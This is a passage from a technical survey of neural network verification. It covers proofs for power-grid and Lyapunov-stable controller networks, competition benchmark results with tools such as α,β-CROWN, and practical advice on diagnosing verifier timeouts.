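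Giraud and colleagues describe this work as the first to verify all operational constraints of large AC-OPF networks. They use "verify" to mean proving an upper bound on each kind of violation, and many of the bounds are above zero. Voltage limits are commonly about 6% either side of nominal, so overshooting a limit by 0.1 would be a serious problem. The true worst case may be much smaller than the bound, but only the network for the 118-bus grid is proven to keep generator voltages within their limits.

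### What a proof means for a grid operator

A proof on ml4acopf covers one network, one kind of violation and one box of demands. The joined network includes the constants of every line, so if a line goes out of service, the operator needs a new network file and a new proof. None of the four properties concerns cost. Giraud and colleagues' networks reached at least 95.8% on their measure of cost optimality across 5,000 test cases, but this does not guarantee the same result for other cases.

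The tolerance on power balance allows a plan to be slightly off. A real grid always balances, so the actual voltages and flows will then differ from the predicted ones. An error of 1% at every load, all in the same direction, would come to about 42 megawatts on the 118-bus grid, whose nominal load is 4,242 megawatts. Only a bus with a generator can make up its own share of the error. The thermal-limit property uses flows calculated from the predicted voltages, so proving it doesn't guarantee that the real flow stays within the limit. An operator would want some spare capacity on each line to cover the difference.

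Counterexamples also need checking, because they may be combinations of loads that would never occur. The box lets each load vary independently, while real loads tend to rise and fall together, and the benchmark's proposers acknowledge that their perturbation doesn't exactly match physical laws. Covering unlikely combinations does make a proof stronger.

An operator can also check each plan as the network produces it. Even counting the time a conventional solver takes to work out the resulting flows, Giraud and colleagues' power network was 40 to 140 times as fast as solving the full optimisation problem. The solver's output shows whether the plan breaks a limit, and if it does, the operator can fall back on the full optimisation. A proof makes this check less necessary and shows in advance that the fallback won't be needed anywhere in the region. A proof matters most when there is too little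 time for a power flow calculation. The voltage network skips that calculation and was at least 6,780 times as fast as the full optimisation.

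## Neural Lyapunov functions and controllers

A controller takes the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and outputs a force or torque. As with the power-grid networks, the verifier has to bound a trained network together with physical equations, here the equations of motion, which often contain sines. Tools can split the input region because few inputs vary, and they usually have to because the region covers a wide range of states rather than a small box around one data point. In 2026 α,β-CROWN received credit for all 142 instances of the competition's three control benchmarks. Two of the three contain only ReLU networks, though, so the evidence on smooth dynamics comes mainly from research papers.

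### What has to be proved

Let g(x) be the state one time step after x under the controller, and let x* be the equilibrium, the state where the system should come to rest. The region of attraction is the largest set of starting states from which the system converges to x* without leaving the set. Simulation can suggest the region's shape, but a proof has to cover infinitely many starting states and an unlimited number of steps.

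A Lyapunov function V reduces this to a statement about a single step. It has to satisfy two conditions:

1. V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region.
2. V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at every step and falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

V can be given a form that guarantees the first condition, so that the verifier has to prove only the second. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses two such forms. One is a quadratic function of x − x* whose matrix is positive definite by construction. The other is |φ(x) − φ(x*)|, where φ is a neural network, plus a sum of absolute values that is zero only at x*.

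That condition rarely holds everywhere, so the proof also needs a region. The user picks a box B around x* and a threshold ρ, and the candidate region S consists of the states in B with V(x) < ρ. The property to verify is that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B.

If this holds, a system that starts in S stays there, because V can't rise back to ρ and the next state can't leave B. The requirement on B is needed because time advances in steps, and a single step could jump over the edge of the box. S is certified as part of the region of attraction, which may be larger than S. Yang and colleagues use bisection to find the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds.

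Earlier work required V to decrease on all of B, and then took the largest set of the form V(x) < ρ that fits inside B. Yang and colleagues show that this can certify a smaller region than necessary, using a two-dimensional system in which each step multiplies the state by 0.9. With V(x) equal to the squared distance from the origin and B the square [−1, 1]², the older method certifies a disc of area 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4. The older method also requires the verifier to prove that V decreases at points outside the certified set.

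### A pendulum as one computation graph

Consider a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Its state is the angle θ from the vertical and the speed ω, and the motor applies a torque u. In convenient units, with 20 time steps per second,

next θ = θ + 0.05·ω

next ω = ω + 0.05·(10·sin θ + u).

The verifier receives one graph that contains all of the following:

1. The inputs θ and ω, which range over the box B.
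2. The controller network, which computes u. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's output at x*, so that the torque there is exactly right, and clamp the result to the motor's limits.
3. The sine and the sums that give the next state.
4. Two copies of V with the same weights, one applied to the current state and one to the next.
5. The outputs V(x), (1 − κ)·V(x) − V(g(x)) and the next state itself.

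The clamp is piecewise-linear, but the sine is not. A quadratic Lyapunov function V adds squares and products, and a controller with tanh activations would add more smooth nonlinear operations.

As an example, the simple rule u = −20θ − 6ω can stand in for the network. The obvious choice V = θ² + ω² fails. From θ = 0.1 and ω = 0, the torque is −2 and the next state is θ = 0.1, ω = −0.050. The arm has started to move back but its angle has not changed yet, so V rises from 0.0100 to 0.0125. The function V = 10θ² + 6θω + ω² works better, because its middle term lowers V when the arm moves towards the vertical. It falls from 0.100 to 0.072 in the same step. Nobody has such a formula for a real controller, so researchers train V together with the controller.

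Motor limits make the region of attraction hard to enlarge. Yang and colleagues' pendulum has a torque limit of a third of mgl, the largest torque that gravity can exert on the arm, so the motor can hold the arm still only within about 19.5 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down. In the example, the limit is 3.33. At θ = 0.5, about 29 degrees, gravity contributes 4.79, so an arm starting at rest falls even at full torque. V then rises from 2.50 to 2.72, so ρ can't exceed 2.5 with this V. A controller that swings the arm to gain momentum might recover from such a state, but proving it requires a V with a different shape.

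### No margin at the equilibrium

At x*, both sides of the decrease condition are zero, so the property holds with no margin, and close to x* the margin is tiny. The first section described the same difficulty with h(x) ≥ 1, but here it is confined to one point.

A one-dimensional example shows how this affects the search. Let g(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x² and κ = 0.1. The verifier has to prove that 0.9x² − 0.81x² is never negative, which is obvious once the expression is simplified to 0.09x². But the verifier relaxes the two squares separately, with a tangent under the first and a chord over the second. On an interval [0, w], its best lower bound is about −0.18w². Halving the interval divides the shortfall by four but never removes it, so the piece that touches the equilibrium remains unproven however often the verifier splits.

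The search succeeds quickly away from zero. A piece [a, b] passes if b is at most about 1.9 times a, so eleven pieces on each side of zero cover all distances from 1 down to 0.001. In several dimensions, each such layer needs many boxes, which must still shrink in proportion to their distance from x*.

An absolute value is much easier to verify than a square, provided that the verifier cuts exactly at the equilibrium. With V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.05, a cut at 0 makes both terms linear on each side, and the lower bound on 0.95x − 0.9x over [0, w] is exactly 0, which is enough. A sine in the dynamics causes no problem here, because on [0, w] its tangent at 0 and its chord from 0 both pass through the origin, so the relaxation has no error there. A cut slightly to one side of the equilibrium would lose this advantage. Yang and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN's branching to favour cuts at x*, reasoning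 that bounds there have to be especially tight. Even with such a cut, a bound of exactly 0 leaves no margin for rounding errors.

There are three common-sense ways around the problem, and they give different guarantees.

The verifier can exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. It proves the decrease only where V(x) ≥ c, for some small c, and separately proves that any state with V(x) < c leads to another state with V < c. In the one-dimensional example with c = 0.01, V is below 0.0081 after the step, so the second property holds with a margin. This proves that the system ends up within 0.1 of the equilibrium and stays there, but not that it converges to the equilibrium.

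Adding a tolerance δ relaxes the condition to V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + δ. Repeated steps then bring V down to about δ/κ. With δ = 0.000001 and κ = 0.1, δ/κ is 0.00001, which is small enough for most machines.

The proof can be finished by hand near the upright position, where sin θ is almost θ. With θ in place of sin θ, V = 10θ² + 6θω + ω² falls by exactly 27.5% at every step, well above the required 10%. The error from this replacement is at most |θ|³/6, which shrinks faster than V, so the decrease still holds in some small neighbourhood of the upright position. An explicit estimate of that neighbourhood's size completes the proof of full convergence.

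Readers of a verified stability claim should check which of these the proof uses, because the first two prove only that the system comes close to its target, while the third proves that it converges.

### From dReal to branch-and-bound

Early work checked the conditions with SMT solvers, which decide whether any values satisfy a set of formulas. The solver dReal accepts sines and exponentials, and it either proves that no state violates the conditions or returns a point that violates them or comes within a tolerance δ of doing so. Very close to the equilibrium x*, every state comes within δ of a violation, so a proof with dReal has to leave out a neighbourhood of x*.

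In 2019 Chang and colleagues used an SMT solver both to guide training and to check the result. Yang and colleagues note that this approach produced only simple controllers. The formulas become too complicated when the controller, dynamics, sensors and Lyapunov function V are nested inside each other, and a general-purpose solver makes little use of the network's layered structure.

In 2021, Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programming. This method scales to more dimensions and can handle neural controllers, but it needs piecewise-linear dynamics, so they first had to approximate the equations of motion.

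Yang and colleagues returned to the original equations and passed the whole computation graph to α,β-CROWN, which they extended to support trigonometric functions and the other operations they needed. The condition requires that either V(x) ≥ ρ or V decreases, and the tool first bounds both alternatives over all of B. If neither bound is good enough, it splits B along every dimension and tries again on the pieces.

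If the box B is much larger than S, the verifier spends time ruling out states outside S, so Yang and colleagues recommend a small box that S mostly fills.

They also keep the verifier out of the training loop, running α,β-CROWN only on the finished controller. During training, gradient attacks that take little compute find states where V fails to decrease, and further training corrects those failures. This is much less work than calling a solver in every round, but nothing in the training makes the bounds tight, so a controller that works well may still be hard to verify.

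The same method produced what Yang and colleagues describe as the first formal guarantees for neural controllers with output feedback, which don't receive the full state. In one example, the controller receives a pendulum's angle but not its speed. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from the measurements, and the verifier has to treat the estimation error as an additional input. The pendulum problem therefore has four inputs instead of two. The graph also contains the equations of motion twice, once for the true state and once for the estimate, so it has two sines. The second system they certified with output feedback is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

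The proof assumes that all uncertainty lies in the starting state and the initial estimate. Sensor noise and gusts of wind are outside it.

### Training for tight bounds

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), by Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, puts bound computation inside the training loop. The method, CT-BaB, trains on boxes of states instead of individual states. It computes a guaranteed bound on the violation in each box and adjusts the controller and V to improve that bound. Bounds over large boxes would be too loose to be useful, so CT-BaB repeatedly splits the boxes with the worst bounds during training. The trained networks therefore suit the type of bound used in the final verification.

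On the 2D quadrotor, the largest system in the paper, verification was more than five times as fast as for the baseline controller, and the certified region had 16 times the volume. Because the state space has six dimensions, the region is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. Still, a larger region that also takes less time to verify is strong evidence that training matters as much as the verifier does. For someone who can retrain a controller, doing so is probably the most effective change available.

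The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN improved the search with Clip-and-Verify, which discards the part of a box where a linear bound already proves the property. This works well for Lyapunov problems because their condition is an "or" that already holds wherever V(x) ≥ ρ.

Suppose V(x, y) = x² + y², ρ = 1, and the current box is [0.5, 1]². The planes that touch the two squares at the centre of the box give

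V(x, y) ≥ 1.5x + 1.5y − 1.125.

The right-hand side is at least 1 wherever x + y ≥ 1.417, so that corner of the box lies outside S. Since y is at least 0.5, only values of x up to 0.917 still matter, and the same goes for y. Without a split, each side of the box has shrunk to five sixths of its length, and the area to 69%. The same shrinkage per side in six dimensions would leave a third of the volume. The smaller box gives tighter intervals for the sine and the controller. Kaulen and colleagues' report includes the developers' estimate of a saving of more than half but no table of results to support it, though this example makes the estimate plausible.

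### LSNC and LSNC-ReLU

The α,β-CROWN team turned this line of work into a competition benchmark called LSNC (Lyapunov-stable neural control). The 2024 version used nonlinear dynamics. LSNC-ReLU replaced it in 2025. It uses a quadrotor, but the team replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. Ladner and colleagues list six inputs and only 275 parameters for the benchmark's network. The proposers say ReLU is its only nonlinearity, so V can't be quadratic. The form with absolute values would fit, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a).

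Each of the 80 properties concerns a random ring of states, those with V(x) between two values c₁ and c₂. A ring whose inner value is above zero excludes the equilibrium, so it covers little or none of the delicate region. Proving the property for one ring doesn't prove it for the others, and a stability proof would need rings that cover the entire set down to a small neighbourhood of x*. For this controller, 12 of the 80 rings contain a counterexample, so such a proof can't succeed on all of them.

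The table gives the 2026 results for this benchmark and the two other control benchmarks. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, then the number falsified. A dash means the tool did not enter.

| Tool | LSNC-ReLU (80) | cersyve (12) | Cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 + 12 | 6 + 6 | 34 + 16 |
| Vibecheck | 68 + 12 | 6 + 6 | 32 + 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 + 8 | 5 + 6 | 32 + 17 |
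| NeuralSAT | 0 + 0 | 6 + 6 | – |
| NNV | 0 + 9 | 1 + 4 | 18 + 1 |
| n2v | 0 + 0 | 0 + 6 | 23 + 16 |
| CORA | – | 5 + 6 | – |
| ACT | – | 3 + 6 | – |
| SuperSimple | 0 + 0 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 0 |

On LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN took 13 to 16 seconds for each proof and Vibecheck took 9 to 12. The time limit averaged about 27 seconds. The narrow spread in proof times suggests that every ring requires roughly the same amount of splitting. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples faster than Vibecheck, in about 0.3 seconds each. Vibecheck took over five seconds on four of them, and PyRAT missed all four.

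NeuralSAT, n2v and SuperSimple solved nothing, not even the eight false properties that PyRAT refuted in about a second. All three normally find easy counterexamples, so they probably failed to process the network or the property. PyRAT and NNV could evidently run the network, but they proved none of the 68 true properties, possibly because the time limit was short or their bounds were loose.

Even with the sines removed, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck have proved anything on the benchmark, so smooth operations can't have been the only obstacle for the other tools.

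### What the ReLU dynamics give up

A proof on LSNC-ReLU applies to the network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. The real equations of motion give a slightly different next state, so V might rise under them even though it falls in the model. The mixed-integer work of 2021 has the same limitation, which Yang and colleagues had set out to avoid.

A bound on the error would repair most of the damage. Suppose the model's next state is never more than e away from the true one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. For the real system the proof then gives

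V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + L·e.

This is below V(x) only where V(x) > L·e/κ. With L = 1, e = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, the guarantee holds where V is above 0.01, but not closer to the equilibrium. The proof that the next state stays inside B also needs a margin of e. So the real system provably approaches its target but may keep moving around it, as with the tolerance described earlier.

Obtaining e is also a verification problem, because the verifier has to bound the difference between the ReLU model and the true equations, which contain sines, over every state and control input in the region. The graph for this problem is much smaller than the full one because it contains no controller or Lyapunov function. Sampling the difference at many points, as in testing a trained model, gives only an estimate of e, so a result that relies on it is not a proof.

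The 2026 results on LSNC-ReLU are therefore good evidence about input splitting in six dimensions, but not about smooth dynamics. Yang and colleagues' pendulum and quadrotor examples are more relevant to systems whose equations of motion contain sines.

### Safety certificates in cersyve

The guarantee in the cersyve benchmark is weaker than stability. A safety certificate is a function that defines a set of states. Every state in the set satisfies the safety constraint, such as keeping a distance from an obstacle, and the next state is always in the set too. The system then stays safe indefinitely but doesn't have to converge to a point x*, so the decrease condition and its vanishing margin do not arise.

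The benchmark uses nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and its input region is the entire bounded state space. For each task, the proposers supply two networks, an initial certificate and a fine-tuned one, with the dynamics, constraints and controller built in. Some of the tasks have nonlinear dynamics, but Ladner and colleagues list only ReLUs and linear layers, so the proposers presumably converted the dynamics as the α,β-CROWN team did. If so, the same warning about approximation error applies.

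The 2026 edition used 12 networks, with one property each. Six properties were false and six were true, as one would expect if the fine-tuning repaired every certificate. α,β-CROWN proved each of the six true properties in under three seconds. SuperSimple, which doesn't branch, found all the counterexamples but proved nothing, so even these small networks need branching. With few inputs and about 90 seconds per instance, PyRAT and CORA came within one proof of the leaders. NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances, which makes it more likely that the file, rather than the type of problem, caused its failure on LSNC-ReLU.

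### Cruise control with a nonlinear property

A third benchmark, adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear, appeared in 2026 with one network, 50 properties and about 100 seconds for each. It came only in version 2.0 of the property format, which allows multiplication. The organisers' report does not describe it, so the "non linear" in its name may refer to the properties, the network or both.

A product in the property could plausibly come from the physics of the system. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v and braking at a constant rate b needs a gap of at least v²/(2b) to stop in time. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. A property requiring the controller to always leave enough room therefore contains the square of the speed, even if the network uses only ReLU activations.

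Such a rule could also explain why the organisers accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one of these instances, as the section on reading benchmarks noted. When the car brakes at full strength, the quantity d − v²/(2b), where d is the gap, stays constant. A car that starts with just enough room therefore continues to have just enough, and the property holds with no margin along the whole edge of the safe set. Rounding then determines whether a tool reports a proof or a counterexample. An engineer can avoid this by requiring a gap slightly larger than the physical minimum, or by assuming a braking rate slightly below the real one.

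Five tools scored here, and three solved at least 49 of the 50 instances. n2v found 16 counterexamples but proved only 23 properties, nine fewer than PyRAT. NNV found only one counterexample, so it must have missed at least 15 that the other tools found.

### Following the system over time

Reachability tools can verify a controller without a Lyapunov function. They start from a set of initial states, enclose all states the system can reach after one control step, and repeat this up to a fixed time. ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying dynamical systems, has a category for neural controllers, many of which use sigmoid or tanh. These tools often enclose the activations with curves. CORA can use polynomial zonotopes, which replace an activation with a polynomial plus an error term. A suitable cubic stays within 0.025 of the sigmoid on [−4, 4], where the best straight line is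 off by 0.100. Verisig instead turns the sigmoid into a differential equation. If s(t) = sigmoid(t·z), then s starts at 1/2 and changes at the rate z·s·(1 − s), so a tool that already handles differential equations can treat the network and the physics in the same way. NNV uses star sets for closed loops too. Tight enclosures matter more here than in a single-step proof, because the error from each step becomes part of the starting set for the next. The result also holds only up to the chosen time, whereas a Lyapunov proof covers all later times from a single step. For a manoeuvre that ends after a few seconds, such as braking or docking, a result over a fixed time is often all the user needs.

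## Finding out why a run timed out and what to change

Timeouts on a pendulum controller and an image classifier look the same in a results file but usually need different fixes. Four checks narrow down the cause: whether the tool supports every operation, how far below zero its first bound is, whether the bound rises as the search splits, and whether memory or time runs out first.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try first |
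|---|---|---|
| No usable bound even on a tiny region | An operation or property the tool can't handle | Rewriting the operation, or another tool |
| First bound slightly below zero | Slightly loose relaxations | More tuning of the lines, then branching |
| First bound far below zero | Very wide intervals deep in the network | A smaller region, or retraining |
| Bound rises steadily during the search | Too little time | A longer limit or a faster GPU |
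| Bound barely moves | Splits in places that matter little | The other kind of splitting |
| GPU runs out of memory | Too many subproblems at once | A smaller batch |

### Is every operation supported?

The first step is to run the tool with a very small epsilon, the same test recommended earlier for choosing a tool. On a tiny region every interval is almost a point, so the bounds should be almost exact. If the tool still gives no answer, loose relaxations are probably not the cause.

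Some operations, most often division, work on a small region and fail on a larger one. Suppose a normalisation layer divides by a number that always stays between 0.5 and 1.5, but the verifier's interval for it is [−0.1, 2.1]. No finite line bounds 1/x on an interval that contains 0, so the tool may stop with an error or return an infinite bound. A square root also fails if the computed interval for its input extends below 0. Limiting the divisor to at least 0.01 inside the network avoids the division problem, but the proof then applies to the modified network, so that is the version that should be deployed.

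A user can find the operation responsible by cutting the network off after successive layers and bounding the output of each shortened version. auto_LiRPA can also return the bounds of any intermediate node directly.

### How far below zero is the first bound?

A first bound of −0.4 means little on its own, because one classifier's scores may differ by 1 and another's by 100. An attack gives a value to compare it with, since the true minimum margin is at least the verifier's bound and at most the lowest margin the attack finds.

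Suppose a PGD attack reduces the correct class's lead from 3.0 to 0.8. If the verifier's first lower bound on the lead is −0.4, the gap between the two is 1.2, and the verifier has to remove at least a third of it. With a first bound of −50, it would have to remove over 98%. A thin margin has the same effect. If the attack reduces the lead to 0.01, the verifier has to remove about 98% of the gap even when its first bound is −0.4.

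The simplest remedy for a near miss is to tune the bounding lines for longer or try different ones. Shi and colleagues compared their tuned lines with Wei and colleagues' specialised softmax bounds on three small attention networks, using 500 MNIST images and an epsilon of 0.02.

| Network | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, bounds only | α,β-CROWN, with branching | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
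| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Big | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

The general-purpose lines did better on the two smaller networks and worse on the largest, where α,β-CROWN was ahead only because of branching. A second tool's bounds are therefore worth trying before a much longer run.

When the first bound is far below zero, branching may not help, as on some of the deep sigmoid and tanh classifiers. To find where the bounds become loose, a user can run a few thousand random inputs from the region through the network, record the range of each pre-activation, and compare it with the verifier's interval. If the intervals are 1.2 times as wide as the sampled ranges in the first layer, 3 times in the second and 40 times in the fifth, the looseness grows with depth. If the ratio jumps at one layer, the operation just before it is the one to change. Sampling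 misses the extremes, so these ratios somewhat overstate the looseness, especially when there are many inputs.

### Does the bound rise as the search splits?

During branch-and-bound, the bound for the whole problem is the lowest bound among the open subproblems. α,β-CROWN prints this bound and the number of subproblems as it runs. How fast the bound rises gives a rough estimate of the time needed.

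The search completes one level when it has split every open subproblem once. Each level doubles the number of subproblems unless some close. If the bound starts at −1.0 and rises by 0.1 per level, the proof needs 10 levels and about a thousand subproblems. At 0.05 per level it needs 20 levels and about a million subproblems, and at 0.025 it needs 40 levels and about a trillion.

Doubling the time limit therefore adds only one more level. A ten-hour run is 120 times as long as a five-minute one, so it adds about seven levels. That is enough if the bound has reached −0.1 and is still rising by 0.05 per level, but it won't help if the bound took twenty levels to rise from −1.0 to −0.95.

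Many subproblems close early, so their number usually grows more slowly than forecast. But the forecast can also be too optimistic, because splitting a curve improves the bounds less as the pieces get narrower. The last part of the run can therefore take the longest when the true margin is small.

A bound that barely moves suggests that the search is splitting in the wrong places. Activation splitting does little when hundreds of neurons each contribute a small error, so input splitting is the natural alternative if few inputs vary. If the tool is already splitting inputs and there are more than about ten, activation splitting is likely to work better.

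MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, publishes α,β-CROWN settings for ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks with five inputs. These settings turn on input splitting, process 1,000 subproblems per batch and allow only ten rounds of line tuning. They are sensible starting values for a small controller. More tuning is usually worth the time on an image classifier, where each split achieves less.

A user can also combine input splitting with activation splitting by hand, cutting the region into four or eight boxes along the most influential inputs and running activation splitting on each box. If the boxes cover the whole region, proving the property on every box proves it for the region.

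### Does memory or time run out first?

GenBaB keeps open subproblems in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU one batch at a time. If the GPU runs out of memory, a smaller batch fixes the problem but slows the run. If main memory fills up, GenBaB is creating subproblems faster than it can close them, and more memory would only postpone the failure.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured GPU memory use in α,β-CROWN. During branch-and-bound with tuned lines, the tuned slopes, which the tool stores for individual neurons, used the most memory, more than the network's weights. They tested ReLU networks, but smooth networks probably have the same problem, because a smooth operation often has two adjustable lines where a ReLU has one. The MathWorks settings include an option that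 lets neurons share slopes, which saves memory but can loosen the bounds.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also spread the work over two GPUs in two ways:

- **Dividing only the stored weights.** Each GPU holds part of every weight matrix, and the software assembles one full matrix at a time. The bounds stayed identical to the last bit, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39%.
- **Dividing the computation as well.** On a network with one very wide layer, this halved peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. On deeper networks it required cruder interval bounds in between, and on one with six layers the final bounds shifted by more than 700, which would ruin almost any proof.

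Neither method would help much with the competition's vision transformers. Their 76,000 parameters take up about 0.3 MB, so they can't be filling the GPU's memory.

The ordinary single-GPU mode enlarges its batches automatically, so high memory use does not by itself indicate a problem. In early runs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a spurious 27-fold advantage for their method because this enlargement made the two versions process different amounts of work. A fair comparison of two configurations needs the same fixed batch size.

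### What branching on smooth operations adds

If a network contains both ReLUs and smooth operations, a user can run the tool with no branching, with branching on ReLUs only, and with branching on everything. Shi and colleagues did this for their four research transformers and for the 2023 version of ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark. The second column gives the number of instances where an attack found no counterexample.

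| Network | Provable at most | No branching | ReLUs only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| ml4acopf | 22 | 16 | 18 or 21 | 22 |

On the transformers, splitting ReLUs alone added 213 proofs. Splitting products, exponentials and other smooth operations as well added only seven more. This may be because a single split removes a ReLU's relaxation error completely but only reduces the error of a smooth operation.

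The two figures for ml4acopf come from two ways of choosing which ReLU to split. The verifier proved 18 of the 22 instances with α,β-CROWN's default for ReLU networks and 21 with the BBPS score that GenBaB introduced. Full branching, which also splits curves, proved one more. On this benchmark, choosing better among the ReLUs helped more than splitting curves, but differences of three instances and one instance out of 22 are weak evidence.

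Shi and colleagues did not test branching on smooth operations without also branching on ReLUs, so the seven extra proofs measure only what it adds to ReLU branching. It might achieve much more by itself. The CIFAR-10 classifiers with sigmoid, tanh, sine or GELU activations have no ReLUs, so all 287 proofs gained by branching on those networks came from branching on smooth operations.

The comparison also affects which tool to use. If branching only on ReLUs proves nearly as much as branching on everything, NeuralSAT, which can't branch on smooth operations, is a reasonable alternative to α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN's ability to branch on them matters if the network has no ReLUs or if branching on ReLUs doesn't improve the bound.

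### SuperSimple, a baseline without branching

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built SuperSimple for the 2026 competition to measure how much simple methods can solve on modest hardware. It runs a PGD attack, then plain bound propagation, then bound propagation with tuned lines. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN, which was the best tool on each smooth benchmark if ACT's 200 doubtful proofs on the vision transformers are excluded. The figures come from Ladner and colleagues and count counterexamples as well as proofs.

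| Benchmark | Instances | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple as a share of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | 72 | 61 | 72 | 85% |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 69 | 17 | 68 | 25% |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 26 | 194 | 13% |
| Object detector | 72 | 8 | 66 | 12% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 0 | 123 | 0% |
| All | 607 | 112 | 523 | 21% |

Branching explains only part of the gap. SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN had a GPU and settings its developers chose for each benchmark. On ml4acopf, SuperSimple also seems to have failed to process some networks. In a test that changed only the branching, Shi and colleagues proved 16 of 22 instances on the older version without splits, a far higher share than SuperSimple proved.

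SuperSimple proved nothing on the vision transformers, but it also proved nothing on the competition's ReLU classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so this failure is not limited to smooth networks. The proposers of all these benchmarks had removed the images that plain bound propagation could verify. On a set of ReLU malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances.

SuperSimple is a useful tool to run first on a new network because it needs no licence or tuning, and because an "unknown" result lets you tell whether the bounds are loose or the search is slow. Its answers still need checking, since it received 14 penalties on the competition's logic puzzles.

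### How input splitting grows with dimension

Halving every axis of the input region five times gives 32 intervals per axis. That makes 32², or 1,024, boxes in two dimensions and 32⁶, or about a billion, in six. The last column assumes a tool that can bound a million boxes per second.

| Inputs that vary | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 6 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
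| 8 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 10 | 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years |

A real search needs fewer boxes than this because it stops splitting a box once it has proved the property there, and it can split some inputs more often than others. If only two of six inputs have much effect on the bound, a thousand boxes may be enough.

The row of coefficients A from bound propagation shows which inputs matter. Each input lowers the bound by the absolute value of its coefficient times half the width of its range. With coefficients 4 and 0.5 and half-widths 0.1 and 0.2, the first input lowers the bound by 0.4 and the second by 0.1, so the first is the better one to split.

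Better pruning helps, but in higher dimensions further splitting soon outweighs the savings. The α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify* reports that Clip-and-Verify cut the number of subproblems on a Lyapunov benchmark by up to 96%, a factor of 25. In six dimensions, halving every axis once more multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

### Changing the region, the training or the network

If none of the settings help, the remaining options change the problem itself.

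Shrinking the input region by modestly reducing epsilon can let the tool prove a property it narrowly failed to prove, because halving the width of an interval cuts the relaxation error of a smooth curve to roughly a quarter. A binary search finds the largest epsilon that the tool can prove. Over a range of 0 to 8/255, seven runs locate it to within 1% of that range. This guarantee is weaker than the original property but more informative than a timeout. For a controller, the equivalent is to certify a smaller set of starting states.

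**Retraining.** A training program can use auto_LiRPA's bounds in its loss, much as CT-BaB trained controllers for tight bounds. This often lowers accuracy. In the 2026 competition, the robustly trained ReLU classifiers for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 classify only 57 to 58% of ordinary test images correctly, while classifiers not trained for robustness commonly exceed 90%.

The cleanest option is to replace the smooth operation with a piecewise-linear one before training, because the proof then applies to the deployed network. A designer can use ReLU instead of GELU, or replace layer normalisation with batch normalisation, as the α,β-CROWN team did in its vision transformers. Swapping the activation in a trained network seldom works, because GELU and ReLU differ by up to 0.17 at each neuron.

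Approximating a trained network's smooth activation more closely with ReLUs makes the network larger. Eight straight pieces, each one unit wide, follow the sigmoid on [−4, 4] to within 0.012, but they need seven ReLUs. A layer of 100 sigmoids becomes 700 ReLUs, each of which the search may have to split. The errors also add up: if a neuron in the next layer sums 100 of these outputs with weights of 0.5, its input can be off by up to 0.6. Without a bound on the output error, a proof about the ReLU version doesn't carry over to the original network. The same applies to the ReLU version of the quadrotor's dynamics.

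### ReLU networks time out too

Before attributing a timeout to a smooth operation, it helps to check how often the same tool fails on ReLU networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances (64.5%) on the CIFAR-100 classifiers in 2025. In 2026 it solved 160 (80%).

The 60,000 preliminary runs described earlier, on six robustly trained ReLU classifiers, provide a larger sample. Of these, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit. This overall rate of 5% understates how hard verification was, because the total includes images that the networks misclassify or that have known counterexamples. The last column, calculated from the figures in Ladner and colleagues, excludes those images and gives timeouts as a share of timeouts and proofs together.

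| Data and epsilon | Network | Proved | Timed out | Timeouts among the properties not refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 6.6% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 1.3% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 2.4% | 8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 12% |

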